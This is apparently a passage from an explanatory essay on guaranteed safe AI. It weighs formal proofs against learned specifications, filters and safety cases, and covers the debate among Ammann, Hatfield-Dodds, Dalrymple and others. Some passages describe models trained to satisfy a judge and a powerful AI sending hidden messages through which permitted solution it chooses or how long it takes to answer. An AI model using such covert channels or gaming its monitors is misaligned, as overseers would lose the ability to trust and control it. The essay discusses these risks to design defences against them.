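A stop-sign detector in a specification has no such safeguard, because nobody has a formal definition of a stop sign to check it against. *SoK: Formal Methods for Fact-Checking and Information Integrity* (2026) points out that neural network verification can establish whether any input in a declared set changes a component's output. A testing body could therefore still prove that small changes in brightness never alter the detector's answer on a given photograph. This wouldn't prove that the answer is correct, since the detector might fail to recognise a snow-covered sign at every level of brightness.

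By contrast, an AI-written formula over recorded facts has a fixed meaning for every input, including those nobody has tried, and people can read it before they rely on it. This is one of Ammann's main replies to critics. She contrasts explicit specifications with Constitutional AI, which trains a model on written principles whose effect on its behaviour is unclear.

The user studies found that people often misread formulas, although solvers can help them. Engineers can also correct one clause of a formula without changing the others, whereas retraining a classifier to fix one mistake may introduce new ones. If the formula contains a learned predicate, the sceptic's premise still applies to that predicate.

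Ammann now directs Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). In the programme's May 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann accepts that formal verification still requires trust, and writes that as AI systems take over proving, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The programme therefore funds tools that help people audit specifications by showing them edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. In the earlier post, Ammann also opposed leaving the modelling entirely to AI, because a mistaken or misaligned system could introduce errors into the model the proof depends on.

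### Why one weak assumption does not make a proof worthless

A logical deduction can fail if any one of its assumptions is false. But the two-term bound adds two risks, so reducing one can help even if the other stays the same.

Suppose a car fails to brake at 1.5% of stop signs. At 1%, the detector reports the sign but the controller ignores it, and at the other 0.5%, the detector misses the sign. If developers improve the controller until they can prove that the car brakes whenever the detector reports a sign, and its behaviour at missed signs doesn't change, the failure rate falls to 0.5%, even though the detector is no more reliable. The gain would be small if the controller rarely ignored reported signs to begin with.

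The second term can also grow while developers work on the first, by an amount that depends on what the learned component takes as input. A stop-sign detector takes images of the road, so its miss rate hardly depends on the controller. On similar roads, that rate is still an upper bound on the failure rate of any controller that passes the proof, even one trained against the detector for a long time.

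A language-model judge provides no such ceiling, because it examines the system's own output. A judge that accepts one in ten of a model's harmful replies might accept nine in ten from a model trained to satisfy it. The experiments on overoptimisation concerned judges and reward models, and their results apply much less to a predicate that only describes the system's surroundings. The distinction is not absolute, since a car's driving affects what its camera records, and a robot that could cover its own camera would be more like the model trained to satisfy a judge.

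For a single controller, direct testing is often still the better choice. The detector becomes worthwhile when many manufacturers can reuse it, and Ammann makes the same argument for specifications and world models in general. Testers can reuse photographs too, but a controller tuned to those photographs could pass the test and still fail on the road. Developers cannot evade the detector's ceiling this way, because the proof covers every image. People have to measure a judge's error rates again for each new model, because each model writes new replies.

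### Three imaginary detectors

**A detector identical to the controller.** Suppose a manufacturer defines the detector's output as "yes" exactly when the controller brakes. The property to prove is then

**if f(x) = decelerate, then f(x) = decelerate**

Every controller satisfies this specification, including one that never brakes. The detector's miss rate is the controller's failure rate, and the only way to find it is to test the controller, so the sceptic is completely right in this case. The same problem arises when a developer proves that a language model sends only the replies that the model itself judges acceptable.

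Using different networks for the controller and detector reduces the problem, but their errors cannot be independent once the proof succeeds, because the proof shows that the controller fails only at signs that the detector also misses. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if two redundant components each fail at most once in n uses, and their failures are independent, both fail together at most once in n² uses. A manufacturer cannot apply this rule to the controller and detector.

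Suppose instead that the detector is perfect, meaning that it outputs "yes" exactly when a stop sign is present. A proof relative to this detector would guarantee that the car brakes for every stop sign in view. But to rely on that guarantee, the manufacturer would have to know that the detector is perfect. Testing it on a finite set of photographs could not establish this, and proving it would require a formal definition of a stop sign, which would make the learned detector unnecessary. The proof about the car would look the same if the detector had an undiscovered flaw, so people can be only as confident in the guarantee as their evidence about the detector allows.

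If the detector is available while the car is driving, the manufacturer can run it on every camera frame and have the car brake whenever it outputs "yes". The car then satisfies the rule by construction, and nobody has to prove anything about the controller's network. Similarly, a company can have a judge check each reply before sending it.

This filter may be safer than a proof. Suppose the controller and the detector each miss 1% of signs independently. With the filter, the car fails only when both miss, which is once in 10,000 signs. If developers instead retrain the controller until the proof succeeds, it may copy the detector's mistakes, and the failure rate could be as high as 1%.

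A proof about the controller is therefore most useful where a filter would be impossible or too late. At 50 km/h, a car needs roughly 14 metres to stop even with hard braking, so a filter that first detects a sign at 10 metres cannot prevent the car from passing it. The manufacturer would need to show that the car never approaches a junction too fast to stop. Unlike a chatbot, which can withhold a reply, an aircraft's controller cannot safely stop acting. And anyone who runs an openly released model on their own computer can delete its filter. A proof about the model's weights would still hold without the filter, but verifiers cannot yet produce one for a large language model.

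Speed is seldom a good reason to prefer a proof over running the detector as a filter. A detector small enough for a solver to handle in this kind of proof, like the one in Xie and colleagues' experiment, could run on almost any computer.

### Specifying less than human values

Many proposals for guaranteed safe AI already work like a filter. Dalrymple and colleagues allow any kind of AI system, as long as a verifier can show that the system or its output is safe. Ammann agrees with Hatfield-Dodds that proofs about the weights of large models are out of reach, but says that guaranteed safe AI does not depend on such proofs.

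Her reply to the intent–specification gap is similar. A specification can just identify states that the system must avoid in a particular setting, without describing everything that people value. She describes a design called *black-box simplex*, which pairs an advanced controller with a simple backup. Engineers prove that the backup can always recover, without proving that the advanced controller is safe. Software switches to the backup before recovery becomes impossible.

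For the water tank, the advanced controller could be an AI system that buys water when it is cheap. The backup just keeps the valve shut. An open valve adds at most 5 litres a minute, so software can give the AI system control for the next minute if the level is 95 litres or less, and give the backup control if it is higher. The level then never exceeds 100 litres, whatever the AI system chooses. The tank can still run dry, because the narrower specification does not forbid it.

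Another option is to specify the safety of the whole system instead of each part. Dalrymple and colleagues attribute this approach to Seshia and co-workers, who argue that engineers may be able to formalise safety for a self-driving car even if they cannot formalise what its object detector should do. A rule such as "the car never hits anything" refers to positions in the world, not to pixels, and is closer to what people want than a rule about one detector's output.

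The detector's errors still matter, because the proof has to assume something about them. An engineer might assume that the detector finds every obstacle within 30 metres at least once in any five consecutive frames. Only testing can support this assumption, so the proof still depends on the detector, but through an error rate that engineers can measure. They no longer have to trust the detector to define safety. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends writing such assumptions into explicit contracts between neural and symbolic components, so that the rest of the system does not treat an uncertain prediction as a fact.

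A dispute over DNA synthesis shows how much the choice of specification matters. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argued that proof is the only way to make very powerful AI safe and controlled. Hatfield-Dodds took one of their examples to mean that a synthesis machine should prove its DNA safe for humans, which would require perhaps a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro replied in a comment under Ammann's post that they had meant something much simpler, in which a biosafety board would approve a list of sequences and the proof would show only that the machine cannot make anything else.

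Ammann suggests a specification between these two. A program would compare every protein in a proposed virus with every protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the virus if any pair might let it into a cell. This check would block some useful gene therapies and miss dangers that don't require a virus, such as a gene for a bacterial toxin. Checking sequences against the approved list requires no biology, but the list depends on the board's judgement, and someone might still combine approved sequences into something dangerous.

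A powerful AI system might also deliberately choose a harmful solution from those a specification allows, or use its choice to send a hidden message. If 1,024 solutions are acceptable, choosing one can convey ten bits. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the solution is unique, so that the system can only provide it or decline, which conveys at most one bit. Where this is too hard, engineers could limit the number of acceptable solutions. A commenter noted that the time the system takes to answer could convey additional information. Few practical tasks have a single acceptable solution, and proving that a solution is unique does not show that it is harmless.

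These narrower specifications exclude much of what people use AI for. Ammann, a leading advocate of guaranteed safe AI, largely agrees with the sceptic about harmful advice. She does not consider the approach promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain to define safety formally. She recommends it for areas with well-understood science, such as electricity grids and supply chains.

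### What the critics still doubt

Andrew Dickson, whose essay Ammann quotes at length, argues that proofs apply only to simplified representations of the world. In his example, engineers could verify the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed or that a transistor would not fail. He would accept formal models as a source of rough estimates, but thinks that advocates promise a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe replied that the 2024 proposal does not promise this, because a specification can set a limit on the probability of harm. That answers the charge of overclaiming, but not the objection that the world model used to calculate that probability may be wrong.

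Hatfield-Dodds also complains that advocates argue guaranteed safe AI is feasible for closed, well-understood domains, but then argue it is necessary for near-future AI in general. Ammann's post makes both claims. They are compatible if people confine a powerful AI system to tasks with good specifications, such as scheduling power stations. Another commenter rightly asked what fraction of economically valuable work this would cover, but the post gives no figure.

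Critics also complain about the lack of demonstrations. Goldhaber and Omohundro (2024), in *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects*, proposed designing a mechanical lock that provably nobody can pick. Hatfield-Dodds offered to bet up to $10,000 that nobody would attempt it or that the attempt would fail. The lock would be a good test of specifications as well as proofs, because its designers would have to define picking. A definition that covered thin tools inserted into the keyhole might omit magnets or vibration.

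Some people working on guaranteed safe AI share these doubts. One commenter under Ammann's post mostly agreed with Hatfield-Dodds's talk and described proofs as layers of "swiss cheese", each blocking some failures but having holes of its own. On this view, proofs are valuable because they confine the remaining errors to where the model or the specification departs from the world. The commenter added that "guaranteed" would then be a misleading name. Omohundro goes further and claims that a complex system without a formal proof of safety is very likely to be unsafe, because powerful AI systems will find and exploit every vulnerability. This may be a good reason to want proofs, but it does not fix an inadequate specification.

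ARIA has moved towards domains where specifications are easier to write. Its Safeguarded AI programme originally aimed to build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through verified gatekeepers. By May 2026, the programme considered timely international agreement less likely, and had moved £18 million from training specialised AI models to building general tools for modelling and verification. Its first focus is cybersecurity. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple suggested a verified firewall for power grids and other critical systems that communicate over the internet. He also argued that a proof checker is much harder for AI systems to cheat than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover all cases. That is true if the specification is strong enough, which is more realistic for a firewall than for a general assistant.

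### Replacing the network with verified code

Tegmark proposes not deploying the most powerful networks. People would use a network to discover an algorithm, have AI turn the algorithm into ordinary code with a proof, and run only the code. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that an AI system could write the code directly, or that interpretability tools could extract it from a trained network.

For an algorithm that steers a rocket, this could remove the need for a learned specification, because engineers can state the desired orbit in numbers. It helps less with recognition tasks. Suppose an AI system produces 5,000 lines of readable code that detect stop signs. A proof about that code still needs a specification. If the specification is "gives the same answer as the original network", code that meets it repeats the network's mistakes. People could inspect the code and might notice, for example,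 that it ignores faded signs, but such an audit would not provide a formal guarantee.

Tegmark conjectures that as networks become more intelligent, they will be able to express more of their knowledge as code. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that hand-written or generated programs will match machine learning at the tasks it does best, and expects that some tasks will still need networks. Rapid progress in automated proof supports Tegmark's view that verified code will become easy to produce, but it does not show that code can replace networks at recognising things. In a 2023 talk, Tegmark said the aim was to make harms such as a designed pandemic impossible under the laws of physics. Physical laws can rule out some events once people have described them precisely, but they cannot determine which advice is harmful.

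### Claims that a safety case could make

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Regulators already require them in several industries, and Dalrymple and colleagues want developers of dangerous AI systems to provide them with quantitative guarantees. A safety case breaks a broad claim into smaller ones, so a proof can support one part without having to support the whole. Different kinds of specification suit different claims:

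| Specification | Example of a claim it could support | Other evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written formula over recorded facts | The agent never refunds more than the fare | The records are accurate, and the rules cover the known hazards |
| AI-written formula over recorded facts | The same claim | The same evidence, plus an audit showing that the formula is faithful |
| Formula with a learned predicate about inputs | The car brakes whenever the detector reports a stop sign | The detector's miss rate on the roads where the car will drive |
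| Language-model judge | The judge flags at most 0.053% of the assistant's replies | The judge's true positive rate for each kind of harm, measured on this assistant's replies |
| Calibrated set of candidate formulas | The set contains the right formula for at least 95% of instructions | New instructions resemble the calibration data |

Suppose a company wants to show that its customer-service agent will not cause customers serious financial harm. It could divide this into a claim about transactions and a claim about advice. For transactions, audited formulas and a monitor could support a strong claim that no payment leaves an account without a recorded confirmation. For advice, a judge that catches 90% of harmful replies might find none in a sample of 10,000, which would limit the rate of harmful replies to about 0.059%. At a million replies a year, that would still allow up to about 590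 harmful ones.

Combining the two claims into a single number would hide the strength of the claim about transactions and could lead a regulator to think a theorem covers the advice. If the regulator tolerated only one seriously harmful reply in a million, the judge could not support the claim about advice, but it could still help the company notice when harmful replies become more common.

A safety case also has to show that the proof is about the system in use. Dickson asks how anyone could know this, and Ammann suggests tamper-resistant hardware and cryptographic methods that tie a certificate to a specific system. When the specification is learned, the certificate also has to identify the exact version of the detector or judge, because retraining creates a new specification. A regulator would therefore need to keep a copy of the detector's or judge's weights with the proof.
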